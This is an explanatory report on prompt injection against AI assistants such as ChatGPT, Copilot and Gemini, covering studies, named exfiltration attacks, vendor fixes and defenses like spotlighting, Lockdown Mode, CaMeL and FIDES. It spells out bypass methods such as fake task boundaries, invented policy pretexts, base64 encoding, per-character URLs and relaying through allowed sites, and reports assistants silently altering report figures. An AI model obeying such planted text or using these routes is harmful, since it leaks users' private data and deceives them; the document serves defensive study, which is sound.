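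Yang, Na and Choi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*, compared two ways of faking a boundary between tasks on a chatbot running ChatGPT 5.3. They asked it to summarize web pages they had written. Some pages claimed that the task was complete and then gave a new one, a trick Willison had described in 2022, which worked in 4 of 136 attempts (3%). Other pages presented the user's request and the page's own opening as a worked example, so that the attacker's task looked like the real one. This worked in 121 of 168 attempts (72%) and took advantage of language models' ability to continue a pattern from examples. The attacker has to guess roughly what the user will ask for, but a request for a summary is easy to guess.

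Those attempts tested whether the chatbot would switch tasks. In a separate demonstration, Yang and colleagues got ChatGPT 5.2 to send an invented birthday to their server in a web address, but they give no success rate. The large difference between the two tricks suggests that ChatGPT had become resistant to a well-known false ending but not to false boundaries in general.

An attack that gives a plausible reason can work even without a false boundary. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) give the example of a request to transfer fifty dollars to an account. The request may be harmless if the user types it and an attack if the same words come from a document. They add that a model may also carry out instructions that a document's author honestly meant for a human reader.

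Attackers can present a harmful step as part of the user's task, which gives a model trying to finish that task a reason to comply. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) includes several texts that worked in experiments. One described the attacker's steps as a security check that had to come before the user's task. Another claimed that company policy required deleting a file whenever someone rescheduled a meeting.

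### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defenses, some meant to stop prompt injection and others meant to stop users from getting forbidden answers. Most had looked nearly perfect in their developers' own tests. But those tests used fixed sets of old attacks, or automated attacks that nobody had adapted to the defense, while a real attacker can study a defense and keep trying.

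The group used adaptive attacks. In one automated method, a language model writes hostile texts, a program tries them and scores them, and the model rewrites the most promising ones. More than 500 people also took part in an online competition to beat the defenses. For most of the 12 defenses, the group found an attack that succeeded more than 90% of the time. On a selected subset of tests, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them.

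The experiments favored the attackers, who had plenty of computing power and sometimes received feedback that Microsoft wouldn't show a stranger, such as a filter's confidence score. The experiments also used test systems, not ChatGPT or Copilot as customers use them. However, an attacker can buy a Copilot subscription and practice on their own account, so the victim never sees the failed attempts.

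### Filters in front of the model

Classifiers such as Microsoft's XPIA filter estimate how likely a text is to contain an attack. If the estimate is too high, the application withholds the text. Aim's email got past the XPIA filter in EchoLeak.

Nasr and colleagues tested four such filters. Their automated search beat three of them, including Google's Model Armor, more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many of the successful texts, like the false policy about rescheduled meetings, contained nothing obviously hostile, so a stricter filter would also block more harmless documents. The group still considers filters worth having because they are easy to add and stop less skilled attackers.

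Another defense, MELON, runs the assistant twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarize the retrieved material. If the assistant tries to take the same action both times, such as sending an email, the action probably came from the material and not from the user. The automated search got past MELON 76% of the time without any information about how it worked. Given a full description of MELON, the search found instructions that told the model to ignore them if it was only writing a summary, and the success rate rose to 95%.

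### Marking the untrusted text

Hines and colleagues introduced spotlighting, which changes a retrieved file so that the model can recognize its text throughout, and warns the model not to obey anything in it. The table shows what each version does to the sentence "Send the figures today", and how often attacks succeeded when GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, summarized documents.

| Version | What the model receives | Attack success |
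|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | <<Send the figures today>> | About 30%, down from about 60% |
| Datamarking | Send^the^figures^today | 3.1%, down from about 50% |
| Encoding | U2VuZCB0aGUgZmlndXJlcyB0b2RheQ== | 0.0% |

Encoding rewrites the text in base64, a standard code that capable models can read. GPT-4 handled the encoded text about as well as normal text, but GPT-3.5 Turbo made many more mistakes.

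Hines and colleagues warn that an attacker who learns the delimiters can type them. Datamarking can avoid this by using a rare character that the software first removes from every incoming file. But all 1,000 documents in the experiment contained variations on one simple attack, an order to ignore earlier instructions and reply with a single keyword. The experiment didn't test whether spotlighting would stop a persuasive request.

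Nasr and colleagues tested this using AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for assistants with tools. Against spotlighting, attacks from AgentDojo's fixed collection succeeded about 1% of the time, while the team's adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. They describe spotlighting as placing special markers around text, so they probably tested the delimiting version, which Hines and colleagues don't recommend. The encoding version might have held up better. Still, the same kinds of attack worked with and without the markers, which suggests the attackers didn't need to forge them. The model could correctly identify a sentence as coming from a file and still follow the instructions in it.

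Repeating the user's request after the retrieved text worked no better. The false security check got past this defense because it was presented as a step toward what the user wanted.

### Training the model to rank its instructions

A developer can also train the model to rank instructions by source. OpenAI's version, called an instruction hierarchy, puts system instructions first, then the user's request, then anything in a retrieved file or a tool's output. The training examples contain conflicts between these sources. For instance, a user might ask for a summary of a document that contains an order to send an email, and the correct response is to write only the summary. This training makes the model more likely to ignore such orders and doesn't require altering the file.

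Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, compared many companies' models on an attack much like those on connected drives. They gave a test assistant a knowledge base containing a secret about an invented "Project Alpha", then asked it to summarize a web page. White text on the page contained instructions to look up the secret and send it out in a web address. They tested each model once on each of 1,068 versions of the attack.

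The attack succeeded 72.4% of the time on xAI's Grok-4 and 14.8% on Meta's Llama 4 Scout. It succeeded 1.4% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 0.0% on OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Larger models weren't consistently safer. Disguising the text, for example by translating it into Hindi or replacing words with emoji, usually made the attack less successful because the models had more trouble following the disguised text.

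Rall and colleagues credit OpenAI's results to its instruction hierarchy training. That is plausible, but they didn't compare the same model with and without this training, and several Google and Amazon models did about as well. Some of the attack templates had also been public since 2023, so developers could have trained their models on them.

MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, let through 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but 96% of the attacks that Nasr and colleagues adapted to it. The researchers also beat StruQ, another training method, in every case they tried, usually by imitating system instructions. They didn't test OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, so these results don't prove that it would fail as often.

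### What the 2026 system cards report

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and test results. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the card's comparison of models on a test of indirect prompt injection. An attacker had a 2.0% chance of success within 15 attempts against Opus 5, compared with 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark, 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% against its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

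According to the Japanese site TechFeed, Anthropic developed the test with the security firm Gray Swan and British and American government institutes, and it contains 28 scenarios and 1,130 broadly applicable attacks. The attacks seem to be a fixed set, so an attacker who adapted to Opus 5 might do better. Anthropic also has an interest in a comparison that its own models lead. Even so, the difference between 2% and 20% is large and suggests that training can help considerably.

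A model's resistance to attack also varies with the task. When Anthropic tested the earlier Opus 4.6 on programming, none of 200 attacks succeeded, according to VentureBeat. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Opus 5 reportedly let through no attacks in 129 browser scenarios, a result The Decoder covered in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. None of these figures measures how often an attack succeeds through a poisoned file in a connected drive.

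The software around the model also matters. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in a web browser and found that improved safeguards reduced the attack success rate from 8.0% to 1.4%. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of agents that run continuously on a user's computer. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 70% of the time in one agent program and 22% in a more secure version of it, partly because that version had fewer features to attack. With Opus 4.6, the rate was about 22% in every program. The paper's figures combine prompt injection with other attacks, such as malicious plugins.

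### Why a low success rate may not be low enough

An attacker who fails once can try again. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that one strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. With *p* = 0.047, the formula gives a 38% chance of success within ten attempts. The table compares such estimates with the measured results.

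| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Repeated attempts, formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, Anthropic's 2026 test | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5, Anthropic's 2026 test | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

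The measured rates are lower than the formula predicts, so the attempts aren't independent, probably because some situations are much harder to attack than others. A model that resists 50 attempts in a hard situation will probably resist the next one. But repeated attempts still raised the attacker's chance of success from 4.7% to 63%. With safeguards on, 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 still gave the attacker a 57.1% chance.

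An average can also hide one very effective attack. Suppose an attacker writes 1,000 versions of a document, of which two always work and the rest never do. The average success rate is only 0.2%. But the attacker can test the versions on their own account, find one that works, and send that one to everyone, so the model's resistance to the other 998 doesn't protect the victims.

An attacker can benefit from sending a poisoned document to many people even if it rarely works. *Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Copilot has 30 million paid seats. If a poisoned document reached 10,000 users' contexts and worked on 0.2% of them, it would affect about 20 people.

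### The Word document that copied its own instructions

Måløy's 2026 work on Copilot for Word shows what happened when Microsoft tried to fix this kind of weakness. His attack changed documents but did not send data out.

*Context Collapse, Part 3* (Måløy, 2026) describes an employee who downloads a market analysis, gives it to Copilot as source material for a financial report, and then shares the report with colleagues. In Måløy's demonstration, hidden instructions in the analysis made Copilot halve every financial figure in the report and copy the instructions into it in white, eight-point text. Copilot did not tell the user about either change. The instructions described the copying as a way to keep track of sources and make the document readable, which is another example of a plausible business reason.

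The report could then pass on the attack without the original file. Måløy attached only the altered first-quarter report when he asked Copilot to draft the second-quarter one, and Copilot halved those figures too and copied the instructions again. The user didn't always have to attach the first file. In one test, Copilot searched OneDrive for a quarterly report and found the malicious analysis in a different folder from the other sources.

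Måløy calls this a worm, the term for a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It spread more slowly than the name may suggest, because each new copy required someone to draft or edit a document with Copilot using an infected file. But a warning about strangers' documents no longer helped once the infected file came from a colleague.

Måløy reported the attack to Microsoft on March 6, 2026. Microsoft released a new version of the editing feature on April 3, and on April 9 he confirmed that it stopped his original wording. He got the attack working again the same day with new instructions, which changed financial figures.

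On July 14, Microsoft upgraded the underlying model to GPT-5.5. The next day, Måløy repeated the full attack on the even newer GPT-5.6. This shows that a newer model didn't solve the problem, though not how well GPT-5.5 itself resisted. Anthropic's comparison also suggests that upgrading didn't help much, since GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 had almost the same success rates.

According to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*, Måløy offered Microsoft another two weeks. He published on July 28, when the attack still worked, but withheld the exact wording. He argues that a filter can't easily solve the problem, because a model has to read a text to judge it and the text may influence the judgment. A separate filter that could only approve or reject a text would be harder to influence, but iTnews reports that he also says it would need to be about as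 capable as the model it protects.

Microsoft told The Register that it had "addressed the findings" and was continuing to strengthen its safeguards. It may have addressed the particular instructions Måløy had sent, but he could still reproduce the general attack. Microsoft gave no date for a complete fix, and later public reports don't mention one. Måløy advises users to check source documents before giving them to Copilot and to review what it writes before sharing it. He also suggests that Copilot record the sources and edits behind each document. This wouldn't prevent the attack, but it would help a company trace altered figures back to the file that caused them.

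## Did the vendors' fixes close the ways out?

As long as a stranger's text can mislead the model, the user's protection depends on whether data can leave. By mid-2025, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had all restricted the images or links their assistants could display. Researchers then found routes those restrictions didn't cover, most often the assistant's own ability to open a web page. The vendors have fixed all five leaks described here, but some fixes left a similar route open.

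### ShadowLeak and OpenAI's own servers

In Zenity's attack on ChatGPT, the victim's browser sent the stolen key when it loaded an image. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack that used Deep Research instead of the victim's browser. Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode introduced in February 2025, spends 5 to 30 minutes reading web pages and then writes a report. The user can also let it read connected accounts.

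The victim received an email from a stranger about a company restructuring. It contained instructions, which an attacker could hide, for ChatGPT to find an employee's name and home address elsewhere in the inbox and look them up in a public employee directory. The supposed directory was the attacker's server. When the victim asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails about a new employee, ChatGPT read the stranger's email along with a real one from HR. It then opened the attacker's web address with the employee's details added to the end.

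OpenAI's servers made that request, so nothing unusual appeared on the victim's screen or passed through the employer's network. In EchoLeak, by contrast, a company could have seen Omar's computer contacting Microsoft Teams. OpenAI's image check, url_safe, didn't help, and Radware saw no comparable limit on the addresses Deep Research could open.

Deep Research at first refused an email that asked for the data outright and another that claimed the user had requested the transfer. It treated the attacker's address as suspicious and searched the web for it instead of opening it. The researchers then named the tool that opens web pages and described failed requests as connection problems worth retrying. After that, ChatGPT sometimes opened the address, but without the employee's details.

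An instruction to convert the details into base64, supposedly to keep them secure, finally worked. According to Radware, the model did the conversion before it handed over the request, so the software that sent it received only a harmless-looking string. The attack then succeeded every time in Radware's tests, though the company doesn't say how many it ran.

Radware demonstrated this only with Gmail, so the success rate comes from emails alone. Radware lists files in Google Drive, Dropbox, Box and SharePoint as other possible ways to deliver the attack, which is reasonable because Deep Research could read those too. Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers and marked it resolved on September 3.

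### ZombieAgent and the addresses prepared in advance

OpenAI then stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses. Radware found that ChatGPT would open an address exactly as given but would not add anything to it, even when explicitly told to. This rule would have prevented ChatGPT from adding Nadia's key to an address and opening it.

ZombieAgent sent out the same kind of information without changing any address. The attacker's message contained a ready-made address for each letter and digit, and one for a space. ChatGPT found the sensitive text, converted it to lowercase and opened the address for each character in order. Rehberger had tried much the same method against url_safe in 2023.

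Radware also needed to keep the characters in order, so it prepared separate addresses for each position in the text. For a block of *b* characters, the attacker needs 26*b* addresses for the letters and 10*b* for the digits:

$$26b+10b=36b$$

Nadia's key, shop-demo-4471, has 14 characters, so the list would contain 504 addresses, plus 14 more to allow for a hyphen in any position. A program can generate this list instantly. Converting everything to lowercase would ruin a case-sensitive key unless the attacker added addresses for capital letters. The method is therefore better suited to names and short codes than to whole documents.

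The data could leave through OpenAI's servers or through images in the browser, whether the attack used a poisoned file or an email. Radware considers the image route less reliable and easier to block.

OpenAI had also blocked ChatGPT from opening an attacker's URLs stored in its memory. The rule Radware planted there got around this because it contained no URL and instead pointed ChatGPT to the attacker's email. In another version, ChatGPT sent email addresses from the inbox to the attacker's server, which automatically sent the same malicious message to each of them.

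Radware reported ZombieAgent on September 26, 2025. Bugcrowd, which handles vulnerability reports for OpenAI, confirmed four days later that it could reproduce the attack, and OpenAI fixed it on December 16. According to Ars Technica's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, OpenAI restricted ChatGPT from opening links that come from emails unless they are in a well-known public index. The attacker's 504 addresses would normally fail that test because they had appeared only in the malicious message.

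### What ChatGPT may open by itself

The December fix resembles OpenAI's broader rule that ChatGPT may automatically load only addresses already in its public index. Once the user types an address into the chat, ChatGPT also appears to accept it for the rest of the conversation, according to Embrace The Red.

The related Safe Url check now covers searches and page visits in Deep Research, the mode ShadowLeak used. OpenAI also applies it in Atlas, its web browser. ChatGPT may block a suspicious request, instead of asking the user to confirm it, and look for another way to finish the task. Small applications that run inside ChatGPT have a separate safeguard that detects unexpected communications and asks for the user's consent.

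A slow leak is still possible under the index rule, because a large website may already have enough indexed pages to assign one to each character. Rehberger suggests that ChatGPT should refuse to visit the same address twice in one session, or reuse a saved copy for a few minutes, but hadn't tested whether OpenAI already does either. With these limits, an attacker with one page per character would receive only "shop-dem471" from Nadia's key, because the key repeats the letter "o", the hyphen and the number 4. More pages per character would weaken this protection.

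He also worries that some OpenAI developers may not know about the check and may release a feature without it, as happened with url_safe in ChatGPT's Mac and iPhone apps.

The best outside evidence on ChatGPT's current defenses is encouraging but limited. *The Framing Gap* (2026) reports attempts to extract confidential information through outside content. Some versions of the attack worked up to 100% of the time when the researchers accessed a model directly through its programming interface, but none of the 48 valid attempts against ChatGPT worked. The researchers couldn't see what happened inside ChatGPT, so they don't credit the link rule or any other defense. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, at the 95% confidence level.

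### Lockdown Mode

In February 2026, OpenAI added Lockdown Mode, a stricter ChatGPT setting for people who handle sensitive data. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as optional and unnecessary for most users. OpenAI first offered it only on plans for large companies, schools and healthcare organizations, then extended it to personal accounts and smaller businesses starting on June 4.

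The current help page, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, lists the following effects.

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Saved copies of pages only, which may be out of date |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show them in normal answers or fetch them from the web, but can still generate them |
| Deep Research and agent mode (in which ChatGPT carries out tasks online) | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace | No network access |
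| Files | ChatGPT can't download them, but the user can still upload them |
| Connected apps on personal and small-business accounts | No live access or changes to outside services where these conflict with the protections |
| Connected apps in workspaces that an organization manages | The administrator decides |
| Memory, shared conversations and network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant | No change |

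Limiting ChatGPT to saved pages protects data better than checking addresses does. No live browsing request leaves OpenAI's network, so the attacker's server receives nothing, whatever address ChatGPT tries to open. The limit also prevents the slow leak through indexed pages.

If Nadia turned on Lockdown Mode, she could still upload the supplier agreement and ask for a summary. The hidden text might still make the summary wrong, as OpenAI acknowledges, but ChatGPT could no longer search her live Google Drive for keys or load the attacker's picture. She also couldn't ask about her own files in the drive. She could turn the setting off for a single chat, but that chat would have only the ordinary protections.

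Lockdown Mode's protection is less certain in an organization's workspace, because it doesn't automatically disable every app there. OpenAI advises administrators to let an app make changes only if they are sure that an attacker couldn't see the result. Miggo's attack on Gemini got data out this way, by writing the user's private meetings into a calendar event that the attacker could read. OpenAI considers reading from a trusted app less risky, though the app can still supply data that an attacker could steal through another route.

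Willison approves of Lockdown Mode because it blocks the ways data can get out with fixed rules, rather than relying on an AI system that an attacker might deceive. He also points out that its existence implies ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker. OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" labels on certain features that use the network support his reading, since the company explains that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address the risks. OpenAI also doesn't guarantee that Lockdown Mode will stop every leak.

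### SearchLeak and Microsoft's list of allowed sites

Two attacks on Microsoft's assistants in 2026 began with a link to a genuine Microsoft website, not with a shared file. Each link contained a request written by the attacker, and Copilot carried it out when the victim opened the page. The security firm Varonis discovered both attacks.

SearchLeak affected Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches a company's emails, meetings and files. In the example that Varonis researcher Taler published, the request was for Copilot to find an email and put its title into the address of an image.

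Microsoft had a safeguard that put the finished answer inside a code block so that the browser wouldn't load any images. But Copilot's page showed the answer piece by piece while the model was still writing it, so the browser requested the image as soon as its tag appeared, before the code block was added.

The content security policy still prevented the browser from contacting the attacker's server, so Taler sent the request through Bing, which the policy allowed. Bing can search for pictures similar to one at a given web address, and its server fetches that picture to do so. Here the address was on the attacker's server and contained the email's title, so the attacker could read the title in the server's log.

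EchoLeak had used a Teams service in the same way a year earlier, and Microsoft's reported fix for it wouldn't have blocked the route through Bing. Taler recommends that companies check their lists of allowed sites for any service that fetches addresses that users supply. He also recommends cleaning the answer as the browser displays it, not afterward.

Email titles often contain login codes, so even a title can be useful to an attacker. Taler writes that the attack could also have exposed private files in SharePoint and OneDrive. This is plausible because Copilot searched with the victim's permissions, though the request he published took only an email title. According to The Next Web, Microsoft assigned the flaw CVE-2026-42824 on June 4, 2026. The company had fixed it by June 15, when Varonis published its findings.

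### CoSnitch and Copilot Personal

CoSnitch affected Copilot Personal, Microsoft's assistant for consumers. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), an AI-generated summary, also lists Microsoft 365 Copilot as affected. But Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), the researchers' own account, names only Copilot Personal.

A link to Copilot could normally fill in a request, but the user had to press Enter to send it. The researchers repeatedly asked Copilot why a request couldn't run by itself, and its explanation mentioned an undocumented setting that Microsoft had supposedly disabled. When they added the setting to a link, the request ran as soon as the page opened.

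The request was for Copilot to search the victim's connected accounts, which could include Gmail, Google Drive and OneDrive. Copilot then had to add what it found to a web address and summarize the page there. It opened the address as it would for any other summary, which sent the data to the attacker. A filter on images would not have stopped this, because the data left in the web address of a page.

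This was essentially the route ShadowLeak had used in ChatGPT. Varonis reported it to Microsoft in December 2025, four months after OpenAI had fixed ShadowLeak. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password, but the complete request Varonis published sent out only a sender's email address.

The researchers also showed that hidden text on a web page could add false information to Copilot's memory when a user asked it to summarize the page. Copilot Personal could therefore follow instructions in outside content, but Varonis doesn't report any shared file triggering the theft.

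Microsoft released its patches on August 18, 2026, eight months after the report. OpenAI had fixed each of Radware's attacks in less than three months. Varonis doesn't explain what Microsoft changed. If Microsoft only stopped links from running requests automatically, the demonstrated attack would no longer work, but Copilot might still open an address containing private data if the instructions reached it another way.

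### Gemini's browsing tool

Google restricted what Gemini could display before the security firm Tenable tested it in 2025. Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) reports that Gemini no longer showed outside images, sent links through a Google address and cut suspicious answers short. These measures applied only to the answer on the user's screen, but Gemini could also open a web page to summarize it, and Tenable used that tool to send data out.

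A plain instruction to send the user's information to an outside website failed because Gemini flagged it as suspicious. But the "Show thinking" feature showed the format of the internal command Gemini used to open pages. The researchers rewrote their instruction in that format, with a blank for the user's saved information. Gemini filled in the blank and requested the completed web address, which sent the information to the researchers' server.

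The stolen data was the user's saved information and location, not files from Google Drive. Tenable demonstrated this way out with a test prompt. It separately showed how outsiders could get instructions into Gemini, for example by adding false searches to the user's search history. An attacker would have needed to combine the two.

Tenable reported the flaw on April 16, 2025, and Google fixed it on June 18. Gemini could still leak data this way when Google stated, five days before the fix, that EchoLeak's image method didn't apply to it. Tenable says Google now "prevents exfiltration from browsing in indirect prompt injections" but doesn't explain how. GeminiJack sent data out by a different route, an image tag.

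### The fixes compared

| Product | Control | Bypass | Fix and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Limits on images and links | The browsing tool opened an address containing the data | Google blocked this use of browsing, June 18, 2025 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | url_safe, which checked images in the chat page | OpenAI's servers opened an address containing the data (ShadowLeak) | Early August 2025; Radware later found that ChatGPT no longer altered addresses |
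| ChatGPT | No altering of addresses | The attacker prepared an address for each character (ZombieAgent) | New limits on opening links from emails, December 16, 2025 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Code blocks and a content security policy | The image loaded early, and Bing fetched the attacker's address (SearchLeak) | By June 15, 2026; details not public |
| Copilot Personal | The user had to send the request | A link sent it automatically, and Copilot opened an address containing the data (CoSnitch) | August 18, 2026; details not public |

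### Why a list of trusted domains can't recognize a leak

Private information in a web address is often harmless. OpenAI gives the example of a link to a car search service that reveals that the user lives in London. The user presumably wants the service to know this so that it lists cars there.

Suppose a poisoned file makes the assistant put a password in a web address where a city name should be. The domain hasn't changed, so a rule that checks only the domain would treat this request the same as one containing the city. To tell them apart, the software would need to determine where the added text came from and whether the user meant to share it. Checking for words such as "password" wouldn't be enough, because the model can encode the text first, as it did in ShadowLeak.

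The domain may not show where the data will end up, because a trusted site can forward the request, as Bing did in SearchLeak.

Lists of allowed domains are still useful. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested an assistant that automatically previewed web addresses, and found that such lists and checks on forwarding worked better than defenses based on instructions to the model. Splitting the secret across several requests got it past simple filters that looked for leaked data. The experiment used a small model, qwen2.5:7b, with the secret already in its context, so it doesn't show how often a commercial assistant would leak data. A short list of domains would still leave an attacker few places to send data, as long as none of them forwards requests or lets strangers read its logs.

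### What each stricter rule costs

An assistant limited to such a list couldn't open most of the web. A supplier's website or a local newspaper would probably be missing from it, so the user would have to approve the site or do without it.

The index rule allows far more of the web but works poorly for addresses that are new or specific to one person. A search for used cars within ten miles of the user's home may be safe, but its exact address probably isn't in any public index. Some websites also ask OpenAI not to catalog them, and ChatGPT then asks for confirmation before opening any of their links. The user can easily judge a readable city name in a link, but a long code could be an ordinary product number or somebody's password in base64.

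Removing working links altogether is simpler. After Tenable's research, Google stopped showing them in Gemini's summaries of cloud customers' activity logs. The address still appears as text, so this is a minor inconvenience for someone who reads logs and only occasionally needs to open a page. It would be much more annoying in a tool people use to find websites.

Lockdown Mode restricts users more than the other fixes do. A lawyer summarizing uploaded contracts might hardly notice it, but someone who uses ChatGPT to compare today's prices or search a personal Google Drive could no longer do so. In a managed workspace, an administrator can let employees search their drive files again while keeping live browsing off. But each app the administrator adds, and each change that app can make, may give an attacker another way to get data out.

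## What limits the damage if the assistant is deceived?

Neither training nor restrictions on images and links have proved reliable, so some researchers now assume the model will sometimes follow a stranger's instructions. They use ordinary software to control what the model can do next. This software records where each piece of data came from and who may see it, and blocks any action that breaks a fixed rule. It doesn't try to recognize hostile text. Google DeepMind's CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, both published in 2025, are designs of this kind.

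### CaMeL: one model plans and another reads

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, builds on an idea that Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools such as search and email. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. The privileged model never sees that text, only a placeholder such as "email summary 1", which the software later replaces with the contents.

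Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains a flaw that DeepMind researchers found in his idea of dividing an assistant into a privileged model and a quarantined model. Suppose Omar asks the assistant to send Bob the document Bob requested at their last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both the document's name and Bob's address. Hidden text in the notes can't make the privileged model start a new search, because that model never reads the notes. But it can make the quarantined model give the attacker's address as Bob's, so the document goes to the attacker.

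CaMeL adds a check on the data itself:

1. The privileged model turns Omar's request into a short program, written in a restricted version of the Python programming language, before any model has read the notes.
2. A separate piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program. When it needs a fact from the notes, it asks the quarantined model.
3. The interpreter tags every value with its source and the people allowed to read it. Bob's address came from the notes, so it keeps the notes' tags.
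4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter compares the tags with a rule. If the rule allows email only to trusted addresses and this one is unknown, the interpreter can ask Omar first.

A successful injection can therefore change a value in the program but can't add a step to it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains.

Writing the program first makes it harder to handle what tools return. An ordinary assistant can read a search result and work out its layout, but CaMeL's program has to process the result before any model has read it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed a reasonable share of tasks only when it had a full description of what each tool returns. Developers can write these descriptions once for each set of tools.

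### FIDES: labels for source and secrecy

In Microsoft's design, every piece of data has two labels. One marks its source as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists the people who may read it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give a rule for combining them:

$$(s_1,R_1)\sqcup(s_2,R_2)=(s,\;R_1\cap R_2)$$

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the source labels of two pieces of data, and *R*₁ and *R*₂ are their permitted readers. The combined source label *s* is untrusted if either original was untrusted. Only people who could read both originals may read the result. If Omar, Ana and Ben can read one file, and Ana, Ben and Chloe can read another, only Ana and Ben may read a summary of both.

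A model's answer can draw on anything in its context, so FIDES gives the answer the combined label of everything the model has read. A single email from a stranger would make everything the model produced afterward untrusted, and the assistant could then do very little. To avoid this, FIDES stores untrusted text in a variable, which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading. The planning model can also have a quarantined model examine the text, or it can read the text directly, which places it under tighter restrictions from then on.

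Sometimes the planning model needs only a small fact, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no, so an attacker controls at most one bit. A choice among *n* fixed categories gives the attacker at most log₂ *n* bits, or three bits for eight categories. A company might trust such an answer because an attacker can't fit an instruction into it.

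Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a follow-up from Microsoft, set out the rules that decide whether an action may proceed:

- The assistant may always take actions without consequences, such as reading a file.
- It may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if the decision came from trusted data.
- It may send data out if the decision came from trusted data, or if every recipient is already allowed to read that data.

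### Nadia's agreement under these rules

In the earlier example, Nadia uploads a supplier agreement and asks for a summary. The agreement contains hidden instructions to search her Google Drive and to include an image whose address contains any key found there.

If a quarantined model writes the summary, the theft fails early because that model has read only the agreement and has no tool for searching the drive. It might still write a misleading summary or include an image address, but it has no key to put in that address.

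The labels matter more if the planning model opens the agreement itself and the hidden text deceives it.

| Step | Labels | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read the agreement, as Nadia asked | Untrusted; Nadia and the supplier may read it | Allowed, because it only reads |
| Search the drive for API keys | Decision now untrusted | Allowed, because it only reads |
| Add shop-demo-4471 to the context | Everything combined is untrusted; only Nadia may read it | Allowed, with the stricter labels |
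| Load an image from an outside server, with the key in its address | Untrusted decision; the server's owner isn't a permitted reader | Blocked |
| Show Nadia the summary as text | Nadia is a permitted reader | Allowed |

The deceived assistant can still find the key in the drive, but it can't send the key to the attacker. A cautious company could also block drive searches once the assistant has opened text written by a stranger.

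The fourth step depends on treating an image as a message to the server that stores it. Costa and colleagues checked their rules just before each tool ran and treated answers to the user as harmless. In AgentFlayer and EchoLeak, the data leaked when the browser loaded an image in the answer. A vendor would therefore have to apply the rules to the finished answer too, which Costa and colleagues say their design allows.

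The rule can also block a legitimate request. Suppose the agreement is genuine and asks new customers to send their bank details to the supplier's accounts department. Nadia tells the assistant to read it and send whatever the supplier needs. The assistant opens the untrusted file, finds bank details that only Nadia may read, and proposes to send them to an outsider. The file and the details have the same labels as in the theft, so the rule blocks the message. It would allow the message if Nadia had named the details and the recipient herself and the planning model had not opened the agreement.

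### What the designs cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the set of simulated assistant tasks also used to test spotlighting. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and a standard attack that names the assistant's tools. The table gives the number of successful attacks and the percentage of ordinary tasks completed without an attack.

| Design | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
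|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant, no rules | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary assistant with rules | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no rules | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with rules | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

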